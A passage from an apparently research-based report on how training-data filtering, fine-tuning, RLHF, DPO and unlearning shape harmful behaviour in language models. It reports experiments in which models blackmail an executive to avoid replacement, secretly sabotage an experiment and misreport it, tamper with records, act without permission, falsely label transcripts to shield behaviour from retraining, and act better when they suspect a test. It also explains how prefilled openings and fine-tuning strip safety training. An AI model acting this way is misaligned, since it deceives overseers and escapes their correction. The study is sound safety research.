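Roland and colleagues tested this on a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised computer code. Deleting a subject's module removed the knowledge almost as well as never training on that subject, and attackers found the knowledge about as hard to restore by fine-tuning as in a model trained on filtered data. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, the gap between models with and without a module widened with size.

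The modules also did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete, as they usually are in practice. When the researchers hid the labels on half the data, the filter let the unlabelled virology data through and the whole model learned from it. With modules, much of that knowledge still ended up in the virology module, so deleting that module removed it.

Anthropic writes in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used the method in any of its production models and may never do so. The tests measured how well the models predict text, and nobody has yet turned one of those models into a working assistant. Some dangerous abilities may also overlap too much with ordinary knowledge for any method to separate them. For example, finding a security flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it.

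O'Brien and colleagues describe a simpler option for developers who run their own models. A filtered model can still use a document in its prompt, so the developer could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive papers. Options like these weaken the argument that a developer must teach the knowledge to everyone's model because a few researchers need it.

### Which harms, and since when

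Pornography was the first kind of harmful data that developers could reasonably have filtered out. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) shows that by January 2022 the makers of the OSCAR web collection were using a list of about 3.7 million adult web addresses that schools commonly use to control internet access. A developer could have checked LAION's links against the same list. The list would have missed explicit pictures on ordinary websites, but PhotoDNA could already recognise known abuse images. A developer who trained an image generator after that date without such checks ignored an inexpensive alternative.

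Developers were warned early about abusive language in training data, but they had no good way to filter it out. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) documented toxic text in web data and found that extra training on cleaner text did not stop models from producing toxic text when prompted. Within a year, Dodge and colleagues had shown that the simplest filter disproportionately removed text in minority dialects. By 2025 there was also some evidence that a moderate amount of abusive text in the data makes a model easier to correct. Careful developers can therefore reasonably disagree about how much to delete, and keeping abusive text is not a fault in itself. But a developer who keeps it takes on a greater duty to deal with its effects later.

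Developers could reasonably be expected to try filtering out weapons knowledge from about August 2025, when both "Deep Ignorance" and Anthropic's experiment were public. The tools already existed, and a rich company could have run such experiments itself, but until then a developer could honestly fear that filtering would ruin its model's science or achieve nothing. Afterwards, anyone releasing a capable open-weight model needed a good reason not to try it. Reflection published Beam in 2026 and left it to future models to detect individual harms. It could reply that the public tests used far smaller models and that the filter in gpt-oss had failed. But in most of those tests, filtering worked better as models grew, and trying it would have added little to the cost of training. Developers who keep their weights private have a somewhat better excuse, because they can also screen what users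 ask and what the model answers.

Filtering has never been much of an option for preventing false accusations against real people, because models can invent them from true and lawful text. Nobody could fairly ask a developer to delete every true statement about crime or every name.

The case for filtering is less clear for misconduct by AI agents. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding examples of good conduct helped more than filtering, so a developer who leaves science fiction in the pretraining data and writes such examples has arguably chosen the better precaution.

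## What fine-tuning and human feedback change in a model, and what they leave

No filter catches all harmful text, and some harmful outputs come from harmless text, so every developer relies partly on post-training to reduce harmful outputs. Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF change how likely the model is to give each answer. Neither method is designed to delete what the model learned in pretraining, and most of the evidence suggests that neither does.

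### Training on good answers

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, give the standard SFT loss, which for a prompt $x$ and a wanted answer $y$ is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to the next token of the desired answer. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it counts only the answer's tokens.

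Bad answers don't appear in the loss formula. They become rarer only because the probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt must add up to 1, so if the probability of a refusal rises from 30% to 95%, 5% is left for everything else. The loss also covers only the prompts in the examples, so the developer has to hope that good behaviour carries over to other situations, which it did not in Anthropic's blackmail tests.

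### Training on rewards

In RLHF, with $r(x,y)$ as the reward model's score for an answer, the developer looks for the model $\pi$ that does best on

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the model as it stood before this stage, usually after SFT. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

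$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The penalty is zero when the new model and the reference model give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the new model favours answers that the reference model rarely gave. The number $\beta$ sets how large the penalty is for a given difference between the models. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), the penalty can prevent unstable behaviour and stop the model from fitting the reward model's quirks too closely.

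For any single prompt, the problem has an exact solution, which *EXACT* (2026) derives in a few lines. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the best model is one where a small increase in any answer's probability would bring the same net gain as an increase in any other's. So for some constant $c$, every answer satisfies

$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + 1\right) = c$$

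Solving this for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. An answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. Shapira and colleagues used the same formula to explain flattery, but their $\beta$ multiplies the reward. Here it divides the reward, so a smaller $\beta$ means a harder push.

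Suppose a model can respond to a dangerous question only with a harmful answer or a refusal, and the reward model scores the refusal 4 points higher. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the training multiplies the odds of a refusal by $e^{4/0.5} = e^8$, or about 2,981. If the harmful answer had a probability of 20% before training, or odds of 1 to 4, its probability falls to about 1 in 12,000.

Now suppose something in the context, such as a long conversation before the question, had made the harmful answer 99.9% likely. Its odds were then 999 to 1, and dividing them by 2,981 leaves roughly 1 to 3. The model still gives the harmful answer about 25% of the time, although the reward and the penalty were the same.

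Neither figure is zero, and no finite reward gap would make either one zero. Making an already rare harmful answer rarer gains hardly any reward but keeps adding to the penalty. If a million people asked the first question, about 84 would get the harmful answer.

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that if the reference model has no chance of completing a task, the ideal solution has none either, however large the reward. But a mistaken reward can make a very rare answer common. If the reward model scores a flattering answer 4 points above an honest one, a flattering answer that used to appear once in 10,000 tries will appear 23% of the time.

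Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims for the same solution. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, it uses the exact solution to replace the reward with the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities. For a preferred answer $y_+$ and a rejected answer $y_-$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right)$$

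where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

### Where real training departs from the formula

The exact solution assumes the developer can set the probabilities for each prompt separately. In practice, the developer adjusts parameters that all prompts share, using a sample of answers to a sample of prompts. A prompt unlike any in the sample may get much less than the full 2,981-fold reduction. Once a harmful answer comes up only once in 12,000 tries, there will hardly ever be one to penalise during training.

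This dependence on the model's own answers can also protect a model. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that two base models with about 7 billion parameters learned harmful behaviour when reinforcement learning rewarded it, while chat models of the same size learned little or none. The chat models' earlier safety training had made harmful answers so unlikely that there were few for the reward to reinforce. But the effect depended on the design of the training environment, so developers can't rely on it in every case.

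Reward models also make mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the tuned model gets further from the ideal as the reward model's errors grow and as the developer weakens the KL penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* adds that the penalty doesn't solve the problem if the reward model occasionally overrates an answer by an enormous amount.

Developers often adjust $\beta$ during training to keep the divergence near a target. They can also replace the reference model with the newly trained one and repeat the training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in the ideal case, $k$ rounds of this have the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $k$. In the example above, a second round would square the factor of 2,981, and the probability of the harmful answer, which started at 99.9%, would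 fall to about 1 in 8,900. The 25% therefore depends on how strongly the developer chose to optimize for reward. Stronger optimization also amplifies the reward model's errors.

### Toxicity that stays in the network

The formulas describe only the probabilities of answers. To find out what changes inside a model, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, applied DPO to GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. They first trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal activity, and used it to find 128 neurons that pushed the model towards toxic language. When active, some of these neurons made particular insults or obscenities more likely.

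The researchers then trained the model on pairs of harmless and toxic continuations. On prompts chosen to provoke abuse, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet its parameters had hardly changed, and the neurons that promoted abuse were practically the same as before. Many tiny changes elsewhere in the network together kept those neurons mostly inactive. When the researchers made seven of those neurons easier to activate, the toxicity score rose back to 0.458.

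Yang, Sondej and colleagues found this explanation incomplete in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They repeated the analysis on GPT-2 and three newer models with up to 8 billion parameters. Lowering the activations of the most toxic neurons to their post-DPO levels produced only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction that DPO achieved. The rest came from small shifts across the whole network. After DPO, roughly half of all neurons promoted toxicity less than before and the other half promoted it more, with a modest net reduction.

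So the change is less localised than Lee and colleagues thought, but the later study supports their observation that DPO barely alters the parameters. Lee and colleagues suspect the KL penalty keeps the change small. Developers want the model to keep its grammar, facts and skills, and a penalty that preserves these also preserves its ability to write abuse. Both studies examine crude toxicity in fairly small models, so they can't show what happens to more complex misconduct in a large one.

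### The first few words of an answer

Qi and colleagues studied which parts of a model's answers change after safety training. They tested two open-weight model families, Llama 2 and Gemma, on 330 harmful instructions. The Llama base model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time and the Gemma base model 85.4%. After the developers' safety training, those rates fell to 0% and 2.1%. Nearly all the safe answers began with a stock phrase. The Llama chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

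The researchers then gave the base models, which had no safety training, the opening words "I apologize, but I cannot" and let them continue. The share of harmful responses fell to 2.1% for Llama and 1.0% for Gemma. In web text, an apology like this rarely comes before the thing being refused, so the base models could already finish a refusal. Safety training could achieve most of its effect just by teaching a model to start one.

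Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each safety-trained model and its base model at every position in a set of harmful answers. The two models differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that, a pattern the researchers call shallow safety alignment. When they supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful outputs rose from near zero to more than half.

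They attribute this to what the training contains. In SFT, people write the example answers, and nobody naturally writes one that starts explaining how to build a bomb and then refuses. In RLHF, the model's own answers to such requests soon all begin with a refusal, so the training almost never penalises the middle of a harmful answer. This is a harder version of the worked example, because the opening of a harmful answer makes a harmful continuation very likely and the training hardly corrects it.

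Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turns this explanation into a proof. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first $t$ tokens. The training signal at position $t$ is then

$$g_t = \mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{Cov}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})\big)\Big]$$

The covariance measures how much the choice of this token affects the harm. The choice may matter a great deal at the first token, where one word leads to a refusal and another to a recipe. If the first 30 tokens already make a harmful answer certain, $h_t$ no longer depends on which token comes next, so the signal is zero and the model stays close to the reference model at those later positions. Young concludes that standard training can't produce deep safety, however well the developer carries it out.

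That conclusion is too strong for some methods. How harmful an answer is usually depends on its later tokens too, since a recipe that breaks off halfway is less dangerous than a complete one. Young allows for this by showing that the signal weakens gradually as later tokens matter less. DPO also trains on supplied examples of rejected answers, and its loss includes every token in them. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a staged form of DPO suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as the standard form, including far into the answer.

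Other recent work still finds this shallowness in ordinary safety training. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues also report, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, that the training signal weakens over the course of an answer. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues point to the preference data, where the difference between a preferred answer and a rejected one often lies mostly in the early tokens. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) describes the shallowness of current models as established and proposes a model that assesses each request before it starts to answer.

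A model with shallow safety training may still be able to distinguish harmful text from harmless text. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the internal activity of safety-trained models indicates harm more clearly as a harmful answer goes on. Inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn makes this signal clearest. Safety training seems to leave this information largely unused once the answer is under way.

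Nearly all this evidence comes from open-weight models, because measuring the effect directly requires the parameters of both the finished model and its base model. Companies that keep their parameters private can make the same measurements on their own models, and published work has given them a reason to do so since mid-2024. A developer that tests only whether its model refuses direct requests has skipped an obvious check.

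### Reverting towards pretraining

Further training can weaken or remove safe behaviour, sometimes quickly. In one test by Qi and colleagues, the Llama chat model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six steps of training on harmful examples. The probabilities of the first few tokens in its answers changed most. Training on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety, so a company that adapts a model for customer service may unintentionally make it less safe.

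Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models tend to spring back to what they learned in pretraining. They treat a model as a way of compressing data, since better prediction allows shorter encoding. From this they derive a rule like the one for springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further:

$$|D_i| \cdot \Delta D_{\text{KL}}(\text{model},\, D_i) \approx \text{constant}$$

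Here $|D_i|$ is the size of a dataset, and the other factor is how much further training worsens the model's fit to it. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, a little further training would worsen the model's fit to the alignment data 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

The derivation depends on an assumption about how the data is distributed, and it treats all the datasets as one collection, although developers use them in order and the alignment data comes later. The experiments are more persuasive. Ji and colleagues trained small models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. Safety also fell more steeply at first in larger models and in models with more pretraining, though the largest had only 7 billion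 parameters.

In 2026, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offered a different explanation of this rebound. They calculate how one step of supervised fine-tuning changes the probability of an aligned answer. Part of the change comes from the new training data, and part depends on the model's current state. In the simplest case, this second part is

$$F_{\text{rebound}} = -p_+ \sum_i (q^+_i)^2 + p_- \sum_i (q^-_i)^2$$

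where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that the finished answer will be aligned or misaligned. The $q^+_i$ are the probabilities of each possible next token in the aligned answers, and the $q^-_i$ are the same for the misaligned ones.

If a model always refuses in the same words, $p_+$ and the first sum are both 1 and the force is −1, which pulls the model away from alignment. If it spreads its refusals evenly over ten different openings, the sum is 0.1 and the pull at that position is a tenth as strong. For a thoroughly misaligned model, the sign reverses and the pull is towards alignment. The rebound therefore works in both directions and doesn't require a special attraction to pretraining. Huang and colleagues observed such reversals in experiments on safety, emergent misalignment and the sentiment of texts, and their tests with more and less varied safety data fitted the prediction.

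They also found that a model that has lost its alignment regains it faster than it first learned it, so some effect of the earlier training remains even when the model's answers no longer show it. This helps developers who can retrain their own models after an incident. The finding also gives them a practical reason to vary their safety examples, because training on thousands of near-identical refusals may produce good test results that the next round of training easily reverses.

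### Deleting knowledge or hiding it

If ordinary post-training leaves knowledge in place, a developer can try to remove it directly. Researchers call this unlearning. A common method trains the model to get worse at some documents while preserving its performance on others:

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}}$$

The minus sign rewards the model for predicting the unwanted text badly, much as Glarou and Jaggi's reverse steps do during pretraining. The value of $\alpha$ sets how strongly the training protects the rest. Another method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), disrupts the model's internal activity when a prompt touches on the unwanted subject. A third trains the model on wrong answers. *K-Bench* (2026) also describes methods that intervene while the model is running, without changing its parameters. These methods preserve general ability but may suppress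 an answer without removing the knowledge behind it.

Developers usually check unlearning by asking the model questions. A wrong answer could mean that the fact has gone or only that the model no longer gives it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test to separate the two:

1. Collect facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events.
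2. Apply unlearning to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts.
4. Ask about the remaining fifth.

Training a model on the year of one event can't teach it the year of an unrelated one. If fine-tuning on some events lets a model correctly answer questions about others that it couldn't answer before, those dates must already have been in its parameters.

For facts from pretraining, the retrained models reached at least 88% of the accuracy of a model that had never undergone unlearning. This held for all three methods at settings that did little damage to other knowledge. The figure slightly overstates the recovery, because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. Even so, the methods had hidden most of the information rather than deleting it.

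By contrast, when the researchers used fine-tuning to teach a model invented birthdays, the model recovered less than 35% of its original accuracy after two of the three unlearning methods, which is not far above guessing. Facts learned late seem easier to erase than facts learned in pretraining, so testing an unlearning method on newly taught facts can make the method look better than it is.

The test can't prove that a fact is gone, because if a method hid each fact separately, retraining on some of them might not bring back the others. It also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts. More recently, Rathi and Radford concluded that current unlearning methods still fail after a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning. In their tests, filtering the pretraining data was ten times more robust.

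Hiding information in a model without removing it works better for some harms than for others. If a chatbot stops repeating a false claim that a teacher stole money, the teacher is much better off, even if a trace of the claim survives in the parameters. Hiding weapons knowledge is less satisfactory, particularly in a model that anyone can retrain. A developer that says it has "removed" such knowledge should therefore have more evidence than the model's wrong answers to questions about it.

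### Safety labels in the pretraining text

One response to shallow post-training is to begin safety training earlier. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (June 2026) propose safety reflection pretraining. They split each pretraining document into passages of up to about 100 words and use a small classifier to judge each one. After each passage they insert a label, "Safe" or "Unsafe", with the type of harm if there is one. If the passage is unsafe, they also insert an end-of-text marker. The model learns to predict these labels along with the text, so it gets constant practice at judging what it has just read or written and at stopping if the label is "Unsafe". The SFT examples use the same format.

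Researchers built an artificial world of drugs and their effects to show that filtering may not stop a model from working out harmful answers. In this world, telling a user that a drug causes heart failure is acceptable, since patients need to know about side effects, but answering someone who asks which drug would cause it is harmful. When the researchers removed every text of the second kind, the model still gave harmful answers in 30.6% of tests where they had started the answer for it. Removing all mention of dangerous effects nearly eliminated harmful answers, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%. With the labels, the rate of harmful answers was 7.6% and accuracy was 75%.

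Li and colleagues also trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real web text. A model that saw the labels only in post-training recognised 80% of unsafe answers, while one that had also seen them in pretraining recognised 91%. Under adversarial fine-tuning, the second model also kept producing labels for longer than the first, which quickly stopped. This is some of the clearest evidence that the timing of safety training matters, although the models were small and the labels' accuracy depends on the classifier that made them.

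The method's resistance to further training relied on two precautions. The company running the model mixed a few of its own safety examples into customers' fine-tuning data and prompted the model to start its responses with a label. With these precautions, the model complied with none of the harmful test requests after harmless fine-tuning and 7% after harmful fine-tuning. Without them, it complied with 20.75% and 79.5%, respectively.

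### Who controls the parameters

A company that offers a model only through its own website or programming interface can decide whether and on what terms customers may train it, check their data, and watch for misuse. If the safety training proves shallow, the company can add another safeguard or withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with its update to GPT-4o.

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up most of this control. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that anyone who runs the model can switch off an accompanying filter. OpenAI also could not take back gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month. People have already published thousands of open-weight text models trained specifically to disable safeguards. Modified image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

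Publishing a model's parameters also has benefits. For example, outsiders needed them to do most of the research on shallow safety described here. But enough further training can undo the safeguards of any open-weight model, so a developer can only make them harder to remove. Before publishing the parameters, the developer should therefore test what the model can do after an attempt to remove its safeguards, because a low rate of harmful answers at release reflects only how the model tends to behave, which users can change.

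## How far better later training can repair a model

A developer that finds a fault in a finished model can train it further on better material. Anthropic's work on blackmail is the best-documented attempt. The company published the original test, its experiments on the cause, and several remedies, including one that barely worked.

### The blackmail test

Anthropic had each model play Alex, an AI agent that handles email for a fictional company, and told it that its main goal was to serve American interests. The emails showed that the company was adopting a more global outlook, and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to wipe Alex at 5 p.m. and install a replacement that shared this outlook. They also showed that Johnson was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used the affair to blackmail him in 96 of 100 runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 runs and the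 Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79.

These rates are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. Anthropic repeatedly revised the prompts to make its own models more likely to misbehave, and it ruled out the ethical alternatives. Employees had already failed to change Johnson's mind, nobody could reach the chief executive or the rest of the board, and Johnson's likely successors held the same views. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the exercise was meant to give policymakers "results that are visceral enough to land with people".

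The test is still evidence about the models. When Anthropic removed both the threat to Alex and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone, so gossip in an inbox wasn't enough to prompt blackmail. Claude Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail 37% of the time when Anthropic told it not to use people's personal affairs as leverage.

### Three explanations

Kutasov and colleagues started with three possible causes:

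1. Anthropic's safety training was accidentally rewarding this sort of behaviour.
2. Other training, such as training to improve the model's abilities, had bad side effects on its conduct.
3. The safety training didn't cover such situations, so Claude fell back on its pretraining prior.

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the third was largely responsible. When they ran a smaller version of the safety training on a small model, misconduct fell slightly and then levelled off. If the training had rewarded blackmail, it should have made blackmail more common.

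They then trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AI systems that behave well, before giving it the same brief chat training as a comparison model. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less, although none of the stories targeted blackmail. A model's predictions about how AI systems behave therefore seem to affect its own behavior.

In a related test, in which the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treats such a prompt as the start of a dramatic story and plays the AI the way its pretraining text suggests such an AI would behave. On this view, safety training mostly shaped how the model plays a character called Claude, and had less effect when it played another character. This can only be part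 of the explanation, because the model still misbehaved quite often under Claude's own name.

Their case against the second explanation is weaker. They point out that misconduct kept falling during reinforcement learning, but those runs used only tasks meant to teach harmless behaviour, so they couldn't show whether training on programming or other skills had contributed to the blackmail.

Such training also matters for other faults. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes defective training tasks, which a model can or must cheat to pass, as a disproportionately large source of misconduct. During a month-long freeze in April 2026, the company flagged more than 10% of the training environments in use because of problems including cheating and broken tasks. So even if the blackmail came from the web, a developer can't assume that an agent's other bad behaviour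 did.

Anthropic publicly blamed stories about evil AI, which is a narrower claim than blaming pretraining in general. The critical essay *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* objects that the research is only vaguely related to "hyperstition", the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it into existence. The objection has some force. Good stories may reduce blackmail whatever caused it, so a reduction would not show that stories about evil AI were the cause. The web also has plenty of stories about human blackmailers, and a model playing a cornered employee could have drawn on those. To test the narrower claim, Anthropic would have to pretrain a model without the stories about evil AI and see whether it still blackmailed people, much as Tice and colleagues did with small models and multiple-choice questions.

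### Good conduct and good reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant with a strong goal resisted an unethical way to reach it. The transcripts were based on tens of thousands of scenarios that they had Claude write. Before this training, Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three tests, which gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Afterwards it still misbehaved in 15%, even though the training scenarios closely resembled the tests.

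Next, the researchers kept the scenarios but changed how Claude wrote the answers. They gave it extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They removed these instructions before training, so Sonnet 4 learned only from the answers. The assistant in the earlier examples had often just ignored the chance to misbehave, but in the new ones it was more likely to explain why it shouldn't. After this training, misconduct fell to about 3%.

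The most efficient examples looked much less like the tests. In these, the user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. In one, which involves no threat to replace Claude and no inbox for it to search, a security specialist at a power company asks whether automated defences should be able to disrupt more of the network without human approval. Claude asks what caused an earlier blackout, suggests ways to speed up approvals, and declines to choose a threshold because the decision should involve people who know the grid.

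| Examples added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Tokens | Average misconduct in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting temptation, with better reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples thus matched a dataset about 28 times as large, but their subject alone wasn't enough to make them work. In the last step of preparing them, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. When the researchers skipped this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

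Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons given in a training example matter more than the action it shows. That is plausible, but rewriting an answer can also make it clearer, more careful or more consistent with the other examples. The experiments show that better answers help a great deal, but don't fully separate the effect of the reasons from that of these other improvements.

### Teaching a model its constitution

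The researchers also tried to change the pretraining prior on a larger scale. They trained base models on synthetic blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about Claude's constitution, along with fiction about well-behaved AI. In some of the stories, an AI sets healthy boundaries or stays calm in a difficult conversation. They then gave the models a small amount of ordinary chat training.

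With a large set of these documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The 65% is much higher than Sonnet 4's 22% because these models had far less safety training, and because it counts only blackmail, while the 22% is an average over three tests. The rate was still falling as the researchers increased the amount of text to about 350 million tokens.

When the researchers turned the same documents into questions and answers, models remembered the constitution less accurately. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that this is because a model gets most of its factual knowledge from pretraining documents, while chats mainly teach it how to use that knowledge. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so they seem to have done more than memorise it.

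A model that blackmails someone in 19% of runs still needs more training. Kutasov and colleagues also varied the reinforcement learning by adding descriptions of tools to chat tasks. The tasks didn't require the tools, and the users' requests stayed the same, but Claude's behaviour in the misconduct tests improved faster. This supports their view that the original safety training was too narrow.

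### What survives reinforcement learning

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the gains from documents and examples last through later training, using four versions of a small model. One was trained only on ordinary chat and agent examples. The other three were also trained on constitution documents, and two of those had high-quality examples of harmless behaviour or of answers about Claude's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning, and the versions that started out better stayed better. However, this reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was unlikely to undo the gains.

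Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) ran a harder test in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained versions of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution, then rewarded both these and the original model for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 steps of this second training, the original model's rate of harmful answers to such requests had risen from 8% to 82%, while the constitution-trained models had reached 60%. After 120 steps, the constitution-trained models gave harmful answers about as often as the original.

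Those models also reasoned more often that their rules didn't apply, doing so before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. One such excuse was that a shiv was "just a small weapon". Training on a constitution had slowed the damage, but once the rewards favoured bad conduct, the models learned to make excuses for breaking the rules.

Giving the models reasons for their rules made little difference in this experiment, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's findings. But the only constitution that justified its rules with a value derived them from America's interests. "Don't help people cause serious harm, because America's lead in AI depends on trust" is an odd basis for ethics, and better reasons might have had a longer-lasting effect. Some good behaviour did survive a separate round of training that rewarded cheating on programming tasks. Afterwards, the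 models with a constitution still cheated less than the original model on written tasks.

Kutasov and colleagues did not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. A developer that teaches a model good values and then rewards it for acting against them undoes the repair.

### When a good score hides a fault

Kutasov and colleagues report that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test, down from 96% for Opus 4. This doesn't show that the newer models are equally safe in other situations.

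Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone afterwards, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on those scenarios. In experiments with Sonnet 4, examples that closely resembled the test also failed to improve results on a broader set of automated checks. Such training can stop the behaviour that would have alerted a developer to a wider problem, without fixing that problem. The advice examples are more encouraging because they improved behaviour in situations quite unlike the training.

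A model may also behave well because it suspects a test. In the original study, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to decide whether the situation was real before acting. It blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it said the situation was a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. The test has also been public since June 2025, so newer models' pretraining data may include descriptions of it. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models that Anthropic had pretrained before it published the original study.

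### New faults in summer 2026

Lynch and colleagues looked for other kinds of misconduct in models from six developers, again in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, an AI company asks an agent to run an experiment that the agent believes will take away another model's ability to withdraw consent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one run, it replaced the data the experiment needed with zeros and reported that everything had gone normally. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, acted covertly once. The other ten models never acted covertly, but all of them sometimes interfered openly without permission.

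In another scenario, a start-up founder wants help hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In some runs, GPT-5.5 detected the fraud and warned investors from the founder's laptop without permission. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should refuse to help in such cases but should not expose the user on its own initiative.

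Claude Opus 4.5 did something similar for a better cause. It believed that its company had published a misleading safety result, and its managers had told it to drop the matter. It couldn't contact outsiders itself, so it gave evidence to a frightened junior employee and helped her write a message to researchers at other companies.

Claude models also did badly as judges of other models. Lynch and colleagues showed them transcripts in which a model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds and asked whether the model had complied. The correct answer was no. Claude Opus 4.8 falsely answered yes 74.4% of the time when the prompt said that developers would use transcripts labelled "no" to train such refusals away, but only 3.3% of the time when the prompt reversed the consequence. Models from other developers gave far fewer false labels under the first prompt, but the researchers had chosen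 transcripts about surveillance and AI welfare, which Claude may care about more than those models do.

The false labels suggest that a model needs more than better values. Claude seems to have been protecting behaviour it thought was right, although under its constitution it should have objected openly or declined. Anthropic may have been more successful at teaching it which causes to care about than how far it may go to support them. If so, the fault comes from incomplete alignment training much more than from stories about evil AI.

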